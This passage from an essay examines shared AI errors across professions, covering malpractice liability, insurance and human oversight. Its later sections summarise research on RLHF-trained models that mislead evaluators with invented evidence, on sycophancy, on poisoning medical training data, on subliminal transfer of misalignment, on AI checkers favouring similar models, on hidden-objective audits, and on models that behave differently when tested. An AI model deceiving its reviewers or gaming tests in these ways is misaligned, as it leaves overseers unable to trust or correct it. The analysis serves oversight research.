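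The rule concerns warnings, so the patient could also claim that the product itself was defective. That claim requires a court to treat software as a product, as the European Union's 2024 product liability directive does. CSIS quotes a law professor who thinks the directive keeps the limitations that made the old one ineffective. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. British law mostly doesn't count AI as a product, so the patient would have to prove negligence.

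A claim against the base-model developer would be even harder to win. The patient would have to show that the mistake came from the base model and not from the vendor's instructions or a document the product retrieved, and each company could blame the other. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use the log of the exchange between person and system to work out where things went wrong. Logs should be especially useful for shared errors, since thousands of them containing the same wrong answer would be good evidence of a common defect.

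Recent cases and statutes address parts of this chain. California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a complete defence, that the system acted autonomously. Yao points out that it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them. In *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, a case about a companion chatbot, the claimants also sued Google as a provider of the technology. CSIS calls *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over hiring software, a live test of what happens when the defendant is not the model's developer. Neither case involves a doctor or lawyer who adopted a model's advice for a patient or client, so the hardest part of the problem remains open.

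Some new legislation could make lawsuits a weaker check on shared errors. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that will let the state license up to five private organizations to verify AI systems, starting in July 2027. Courts will give the organizations' findings a defined weight as evidence. Under an Ohio bill that was still in committee in early August, verification would create a presumption against liability for the kinds of harm it covers. A claimant could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as concealing a known risk. If the verifier missed an unintentional flaw in a popular model, every user would have the same defence. CSIS favours licensed verification, but its report was sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea.

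A simpler remedy would be to apply strict liability (liability without fault), which Utter preferred, to the company that can correct the model. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would duplicate insurance that people already have and greatly increase its total cost. Potential victims could be worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded that cost. This is a serious objection to strict liability for every AI harm, but it has less force where negligence law would hold nobody responsible for a correctable flaw.

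### What one shared error does to an insurer

Suppose an insurer has sold malpractice policies to 10,000 doctors. Each has an independent 1% chance of a claim in any year, and a claim costs $500,000. The insurer expects about 100 claims a year, costing $50 million. In roughly 19 years out of 20 it will have between 80 and 120 claims, so it can charge each doctor $5,000 plus its expenses and be fairly confident of paying every claim.

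If a flaw in a shared model led to a successful claim against a fifth of the policyholders, it would add 2,000 claims and $1 billion in losses, equal to the losses from twenty ordinary years.

If the chance of such a failure is 1% a year, it adds an average of only 20 claims a year, or $1,000 per policy. The insurer could cover independent claims by charging that extra $1,000, with little additional capital, but because these claims arrive together, it needs access to another $1 billion. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is $80 million a year, or $8,000 per policy. The basic premium therefore rises from $5,000 to $14,000, and $8,000 of the increase is due to the correlation.

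Insurers usually deal with large risks by selling more policies or by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A company worried about hurricanes in Florida can also insure houses in Oregon. But insuring doctors in both states won't spread the risk if they use the same model. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, makes a similar point in a paper called "Smart Systems, Blind Spots". Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that a flaw in a popular model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once, without the limits of place and time that natural catastrophes usually have.

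According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the insurance industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a mistake by one AI provider that leads to 1,000 or even 10,000 claims at once.

Late discovery concentrates the claims further. Many malpractice policies cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. If a fault lasts seven years, as QRISK2's did, nearly all the claims may arrive in the year someone finds it.

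The custom defence adds another all-or-nothing risk. If courts accept it, the insurer pays no damages, though defending 2,000 claims at $50,000 each would still cost $100 million. If the first court rejects it, the other patients will copy the winning argument. An insurer that put the chance of losing at 10% would expect to pay 200 claims on average, but could pay almost none or all 2,000.

Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, have so far been less worried than this arithmetic warrants. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms in the London insurance market, surveyed its members about AI. They rated wrong professional advice as the most serious of four scenarios, and 58% thought a loss could reach the full policy limit. Yet 89% considered their clients' existing safeguards adequate. No scenario drew more than 19 responses, so 89% was about 17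 people. The survey also asked about the size of each loss, not about thousands of losses at once, so it is poor evidence against the worry about correlated errors.

### Excluding AI from the policy

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so they could cover a doctor's or lawyer's use of it without the insurer having charged for the risk. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis that found professional liability insurers adding either explicit terms for covering AI or absolute exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026.

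Insurers including AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026, though AIG says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Berkley's exclusion is the broadest. It applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation that AI was used could be enough to remove the cover.

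A lawyer with a policy like that may lose her cover if she consults a model, but if consulting one has become customary, she may be negligent for not doing so. Checking the answer carefully wouldn't restore the cover, because even a lawyer who rejects the model's advice has used it. Her clients are also worse off, since few individual lawyers could pay a $500,000 judgment themselves.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think fears about insurability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted." Existing policies already cover some AI liability, and they expect specialized insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, from very little to $16.6 billion a year in the United States. They are probably right about ordinary AI mistakes, which an insurer can pool, but correlated mistakes are harder to insure. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability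 Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Several products publicly offered cover for false outputs, but none covered the combined losses of many insurers' clients when one model fails.

### One event or thousands

Even a policy that covers AI errors may not specify how many claims a repeated error counts as. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, summarize another Lloyd's Market Association report, which warns that insurers could treat repeated AI errors as one claim, with a single limit and deductible, or as many separate claims.

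Suppose a law firm's policy pays up to $5 million per claim after the firm has paid the first $50,000, with no limit on the yearly total. The firm misses the same kind of deadline for 40 clients.

| Loss per client | Total loss | Insurer pays if it is one claim | Insurer pays if it is 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $20 million | $5 million | $18 million |
| $40,000 | $1.6 million | $1.55 million | Nothing |

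If the losses are large, the firm will argue that it made 40 separate mistakes and the insurer will argue that there was only one. If the losses are small, each will argue the opposite. Both positions are reasonable, because one flaw in the model caused every error, but in each file a lawyer also failed to check the model's answer.

The insurer and its reinsurer can have the same dispute. Suppose the reinsurer has agreed to pay up to $500 million of any loss above $100 million from a single event. If the 2,000 malpractice claims, at $500,000 each, count as one event, the insurer recovers $500 million. If each claim is a separate event, none reaches $100 million and the insurer recovers nothing. Disputes over contract wording can last for years. Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack until January 2024, according to CSIS.

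### Could premiums keep a profession diverse?

In principle, insurers could counter the legal pressure to use the same tool as everyone else. Suppose half of the 2,000 doctors who use the popular model switch to an equally accurate one whose failures are independent. The largest likely loss from one failure falls from $1 billion to $500 million, which saves the insurer $40 million a year in payments to investors. The insurer could waive the entire $14,000 premium for the 1,000 doctors who switched and still save money.

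The saving depends on the two models' flaws being independent. If half of one model's serious flaws also affect the other, the chance of a $1 billion year falls only from 1% to 0.5%, and an insurer that wants to be able to survive such a year would still have to hold as much money as before. Leung and colleagues likewise regard spreading work across providers as one of the earliest practical remedies, provided the second source isn't one in name only.

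Insurers can't price the risk of many clients relying on the same AI model if they don't know which models their clients use. The Lloyd's Market Association describes insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI" and says they collect little data on it when they sell a policy. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, list this lack of information among the three main obstacles to insuring AI, along with the size of the largest possible loss and of the average loss. Demand is high, with more than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers they surveyed wanting AI cover.

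Some insurers have begun sending out questionnaires, which cover staff training, usage policies and human review, according to Francis-Pike and colleagues. Good answers should mean fewer errors per firm, but insurers can't tell from them how many other clients would make the same error. A careful firm that uses the most popular model adds as much to the concentration of risk as a careless one. To measure that concentration, insurers would need to ask for the product, base model and version, and a doctor may know only the product.

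Without estimates of how different tools' errors correlate, insurers could easily make a profession more uniform. They can more easily see that one tool has a good safety record, so they may offer discounts for the tool with the longest record. Froomkin and colleagues expected malpractice insurers to insist on the better machine. Cyber insurance is not an encouraging precedent. CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their clients' security.

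Larger insurance schemes could help pay for a disaster without doing much to diversify the models a profession uses. Leung and colleagues suggest that members of one sector could insure one another and buy outside protection against the largest losses. A pool of doctors would then include many users of the same model. A government guarantee could cover losses that private insurers can't, as it does for terrorism and nuclear accidents in the United States, but insurers would then have less reason to charge extra for a popular model. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that private AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates on incident data, monitoring and standards.

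Leung and colleagues expect something more modest first, such as explicit limits on losses from one provider's failure. These limits could encourage doctors to use a wider range of models, even if the insurer didn't know in advance which ones they used. Suppose the insurer will pay at most $100 million in total for any one model's failure, divided equally among the affected policyholders. If 2,000 doctors each face a $500,000 claim over a popular model, each gets $50,000. If only 200 doctors face such claims over a rarer model, each gets the full $500,000. A doctor who knew how many colleagues used each model would therefore have a reason to choose the rarer one. Until enough doctors did so, patients injured by the popular model would bear much of the loss.

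## What this means for human oversight of subtly flawed AI

Human oversight, unlike lawsuits and insurance, is supposed to work before an error does harm. People review an AI system's outputs or conduct and have the power to reject, correct or stop it. Examples include a doctor checking a model's diagnosis and a worker paid by an AI company to rate a new model's answers. Both will have the most trouble with subtle flaws, which cause errors that a competent reviewer would usually miss in a single case.

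### When a reviewer helps

Oversight rests on the premise that the reviewer sometimes knows better than the system and will act on it. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, but she also spoils a share *f* of its right ones. She improves the results only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

A reviewer whose skill never changes can go from useful to harmful as the AI system she checks improves. Suppose she corrects half of the system's errors. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, she does more good than harm as long as she wrongly changes fewer than 5.6% of its right answers. If it is wrong 2% of the time, that limit falls to about 1%, and at 0.5% it falls to about 0.25%.

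*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items in oversight tasks from several fields. Always knowing which of them to believe would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone, but simply combining the two sets of judgments raised it by only 0.4 points. Most of the potential benefit was lost because nobody could tell when to trust the people.

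The professions offer unusually good conditions for human oversight of AI. Doctors and lawyers have years of training, can lose their licences and often know things about the patient or client that the model doesn't. If they go along with a model's mistakes, less qualified reviewers probably will too.

In the experiments with planted errors, wrong advice considerably lowered doctors' accuracy even though they faced no lawsuits. Habit and trust seem to be enough to make people defer. Raters may therefore defer to a flawed model too, even though they lack the special reason that malpractice law gives professionals to agree with a customary tool, and a company can pay them for accuracy.

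### How training can leave the faults that people miss

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the last stage of training a language model. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to get higher predicted ratings. Raters can mark an answer down only for faults they notice, so the training removes those faults much more thoroughly than the faults they miss.

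To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model starts with 1,000 visible faults, which raters usually notice, and 1,000 hidden faults, which they usually miss. Training removes 95% of the visible faults and 20% of the hidden ones. A reviewer then catches 90% of the remaining visible faults and 5% of the remaining hidden ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible faults | 1,000 | 50 |
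| Hidden faults | 1,000 | 800 |
| Faults the reviewer catches | 950 | 85 |
| Faults the reviewer misses | 1,050 | 765 |

After training, 94% of the remaining faults are the kind that reviewers miss. The model is much better than it was, and fewer faults get past the reviewer. But she now catches only 10% of the model's faults, compared with 47.5% before. If her hospital assumed that she still caught nearly half, it would infer from her 85 catches that the model had about 180 faults, when it had 850. A second reviewer with similar training wouldn't help much, since she would tend to miss the same faults.

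Training might also make individual faults harder to see, which does not happen in this example. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge the outputs. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw the model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

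The table compares people's judgments before and after RLHF. The researchers used two rewards for the reading task, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs people accepted, before | After | Judgments that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
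| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. In the first row, people who saw the trained model's arguments did worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so laziness doesn't explain the results.

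The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few tests people were likely to try. One of its programs passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right, the models were correct more often and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the flawed reward rather than this kind of training in general. But correct answers are hard to establish in medicine or law, which is why developers use ratings.

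The models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. The programming reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem, not from human ratings. The evaluators might also have done better with more time. But many doctors have less than ten minutes to check an answer, so the time limits make the study more relevant to ordinary clinical work than to a careful audit.

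*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark about marketplace advice, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The study measured the model's language, so it is weaker evidence that anyone made a worse decision.

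### A mistaken objective

Tools used by many professionals can share a flaw because developers across an industry trained them toward the same wrong target, as with the hospital risk scores that predicted costs instead of illness.

Training language models for human approval may give them the same flaw. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences skews the reward and then the model's behaviour. If raters like answers that agree with them, every developer who relies on ratings could end up with an overly agreeable model, even if the developers share no code or data.

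*When Helpfulness Backfires* tested this weakness using the brand and generic names of common drugs. A request to warn patients off a branded drug and recommend its generic version as safer, for example, is illogical because both contain the same active ingredient. Models didn't reliably refuse such requests even when they had the knowledge to recognize the mistake, so a test of drug knowledge would have missed the problem.

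If half the people in a specialty already believe the same outdated claim, a model that tends to agree with its users could confirm it for all of them, and each would think they had checked the claim.

### Corrupted training data

Models can also learn the same falsehood from the same text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large text collection that developers often use for training. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words and word fragments), or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation.

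The corrupted models were more likely to spread medical errors but scored as well as clean ones on the tests that researchers routinely use for medical models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions in response to prompts designed to provoke them. The effect is modest, and ordinary questions might produce a smaller one, but it is more worrying that the standard tests missed it. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports much the same for GPT-4o after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) with corrupted medical data.

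A doctor would find this kind of flaw hard to spot because the model would still be right about nearly everything else. Her good experience with it would be weak evidence that it was right about the few subjects the false text covered.

Alber and colleagues had more success when they compared the models' statements with biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content. A knowledge graph doesn't generate text learned from the web, so it won't necessarily repeat the model's mistake, but it can't be used to check a claim about a relationship it doesn't contain.

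False alarms could limit the screen's use. About 81% of the passages it flagged were harmful, but that figure depends on how common harmful passages were in the test. If half the test passages were harmful, the screen must also have flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. In everyday use, where perhaps 100 passages in 10,000 are harmful, it would then catch 92 of them and raise about 2,100 false alarms. A doctor who saw those alerts would soon ignore them, so the screen may be more useful to a vendor looking for patterns than to someone treating a patient.

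### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, can make a small model nearly as good as a large one, but it can also pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. In Cloud and colleagues' original experiments on "subliminal learning", a teacher that liked owls produced sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The numbers contained no reference to owls, so a person checking the training data would have found nothing to remove.

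Researchers disagree about how closely related the two models must be. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only between models that began training with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that in openly available models the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

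*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer without that method and between quite different models, but it was much weaker. When the teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of students came to prefer the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than any comparison student did. Their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every comparison student, and their preference typically rose by 0.8 points.

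They also replaced the teacher's numbers with randomly drawn ones, keeping each number's frequency the same. In the Pythia models, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained. The preference was therefore largely hidden in how often each number appeared, which no reader would think to question.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, found that unsafe and untruthful behaviour can spread from one model to another. They trained models on bad examples from medicine, finance or sport, then used those models to teach others on harmless prompts. The student models became worse even when they wrote all their own practice answers and the teacher model only supplied the probability it gave each word. A company that carefully filtered its training text would therefore still need to know whether the teacher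 model was sound.

The bad behaviour spread more readily between similar tasks than between similar subjects. A model that had learned to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. A hospital that tested only a model's summaries could therefore miss a serious problem with its advice. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher model's trait can appear in the student model as a different but related trait, so even testing for the original trait may not be enough.

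Several vendors serving the same profession may have distilled their products from one teacher model. The evidence suggests that this is most dangerous when the products also share a base model. None of these experiments passed a specific clinical mistake through unrelated data, so it is still uncertain how much of a profession's shared error could arise this way.

### Using AI to check AI

People usually address the limits of human reviewers by having another model do some of the checking. It can review far more outputs than a person and doesn't get tired. Ghanem describes a 2025 competition in which automated systems, working without human help, found 54 of 63 security flaws the organizers had planted in software, as well as 18 real flaws nobody had known about.

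Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that using one AI model to check another works less well when the models make similar mistakes. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because the similar models were often more accurate, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

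In one case, a large Qwen model ranked a smaller Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. It judged the smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and the Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Models also learned most from supervisors whose mistakes had differed most from their own before training. When researchers trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialized in the task, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' average of 79.2%.

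If more capable models continue to make more similar errors, as Goel and colleagues found across 130 models, AI checkers will become less independent just as people start to rely on them more. However, the study used multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish that similarity caused AI judges to favor models like themselves. Its measure also assumes that independent models would make each wrong choice equally often, so it probably overstates how much of the similarity comes from the models themselves.

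Ghanem proposes a more direct test, which divides the rate at which the checker misses the first model's errors by the rate at which it misses errors planted from an unrelated source. If a checker misses 40% of the first model's errors but 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4. A vendor that tested the checker only on planted errors would advertise a 90% catch rate for a tool that catches 60% of the first model's errors.

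A very different model, a fixed rule or a mathematical proof can restore independence for the kinds of fault it covers, so he doesn't conclude that a person must check everything. He leaves it to people to decide what the system should do, answer for the result and stop the system when its own checks can't be trusted.

### Giving people the cases they are better at

People and AI can do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes and someone can tell which to believe. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers were factually accurate. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1% and a majority vote of people 80.6%.

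The researchers ran the AI checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority of people was right 71.3% of the time. Having people judge only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

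When people could see the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if it was right and worse if it was wrong. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With practice, people working alone improved to 82.7% accuracy. After that, search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

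This design is promising but poorly suited to catching subtle flaws. The AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where it was confident, so no person looked at those. Those 125 errors made up about three-quarters of the errors left in the best version of the system. A model that has learned something false will often repeat it with confidence in all 50 runs. A hospital using this approach should also have people check a random sample of the confident answers.

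*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) builds on this work and likewise holds that success requires humans and AI to make different errors, and a way to exploit the difference. If clinicians have already adopted the model's standard for a normal scan, giving them the cases it is uncertain about won't help much.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Investigators looking for a flaw have advantages over people who review one answer at a time. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the reward models used for RLHF. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The three successful teams could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions.

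The result supports using several methods, but it is weaker evidence for using several teams. The teams differed in what they could see as well as in how they thought, and five more teams that could only ask the model questions might have failed too. Most hospitals and law firms can only ask questions of the AI products they buy.

The investigators also knew there was something to find, and the researchers had put it there. An accidental flaw in a medical model might have no single objective behind it and leave no suspicious documents in the training data. The audit is good evidence that a determined search can find flaws that ordinary use would miss, but it doesn't show how often such a search would succeed.

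### The case for relying less on individual reviewers

There are good reasons to think weak human review needn't be a disaster. One is that a central tester can find flaws that a busy doctor might miss. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could measure how badly people were misled. A national laboratory could likewise spend a month establishing the right answers to difficult cases, and every hospital would benefit.

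The tester has to include the right cases, and even a large random test may contain only one case of a rare kind. A single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake, so the tester would need to notice what was unusual about the case and try more like it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence of safety. It recommends adding deliberate misinformation to the tests, comparing outputs with medical knowledge bases and monitoring the model in use. It also warns that false instructions hidden in a document the model retrieves are often a more pressing risk than corrupted training data. A test of the model alone wouldn't cover these hidden instructions.

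Once someone finds a flaw, a central fix can work very well. Askin and colleagues found that good training data from almost any single combination of subject and task nearly eliminated the bad behaviour in the others. A sound teacher had a similar effect.

Developers could also look inside the model instead of judging what it writes. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) traces an inherited trait to a measurable change in a model's internal activity, then uses that measurement to control the trait during training. This could catch a problem before the product reached any professional, but the developer would have to know which trait to measure.

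A more serious limitation is that success with deliberately planted flaws is poor evidence that a method will find accidental ones. Earlier researchers built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and it was almost perfect at detecting bad programs from a model they had trained to write them. Wen and colleagues found that an improved version did little better than guessing on misleading programs produced by ordinary RLHF.

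The strongest objection to human review is that many models already outperform their reviewers. If a model is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, few doctors could review every answer without introducing more errors than they corrected. On this view, the profession should follow the model and stop treating a reviewer's signature as a safeguard.

That is a good argument against asking doctors to override individual answers, but people still need to check the system. Suppose a model handles 100,000 cases and is always wrong about one kind that makes up 1% of them. A hospital picks 1,000 of the cases at random and asks doctors to judge them without seeing the model's answers. About ten will be of the affected kind, and if unaided doctors get that kind right 90% of the time, they will disagree with the model on about nine. Most other disagreements will be the doctors' own mistakes, but a specialist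 who sorts all the disagreements by type should notice the cluster. The hospital has then found the flaw while letting the model's answer stand in every other case.

This works only if unaided doctors can get such cases right. If they can't, the hospital needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's first impression, such as a biopsy result or a later outcome.

### If a system behaves differently when tested

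Everything so far applies to ordinary flaws, which cause the same kind of mistake in a test as in use. A model that learned a false drug interaction from the web is no more likely to answer correctly when an examiner asks about it than when a doctor does. More test cases, better answer keys and varied checkers all improve the chance of finding the error. Professionals can reasonably defer more to a model that has passed such tests, provided someone keeps checking a sample of real cases.

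Those conclusions depend on systems behaving in use much as they do in tests. Jain and colleagues warn that more capable models might learn to scheme and to sabotage the people or systems that rate them. If a system did behave differently when tested, a central laboratory's failure to find flaws would be much weaker evidence that there were none, and running ten times as many tests might not help. Retraining could also appear to work without changing what the system did for patients.

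Real cases would then become more valuable as evidence. The hospital in the example could choose its 1,000 cases after the model had answered all 100,000, so the model couldn't tell from a case whether someone would check it. Later outcomes would help for the same reason. Examining the model's internals would also become more important because it doesn't rely on outputs alone, but the probe's failure on unintended flaws is a reason not to depend on this method.

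This possibility also strengthens the case for keeping some professionals who don't use the model. When a flaw is ordinary, they are one useful check among several, and central testing may be cheaper. But if tests can't be trusted, these professionals may be the only reviewers whose judgment the system hasn't influenced. A hospital also can't safely switch the system off unless some of its staff still know how to work without it.
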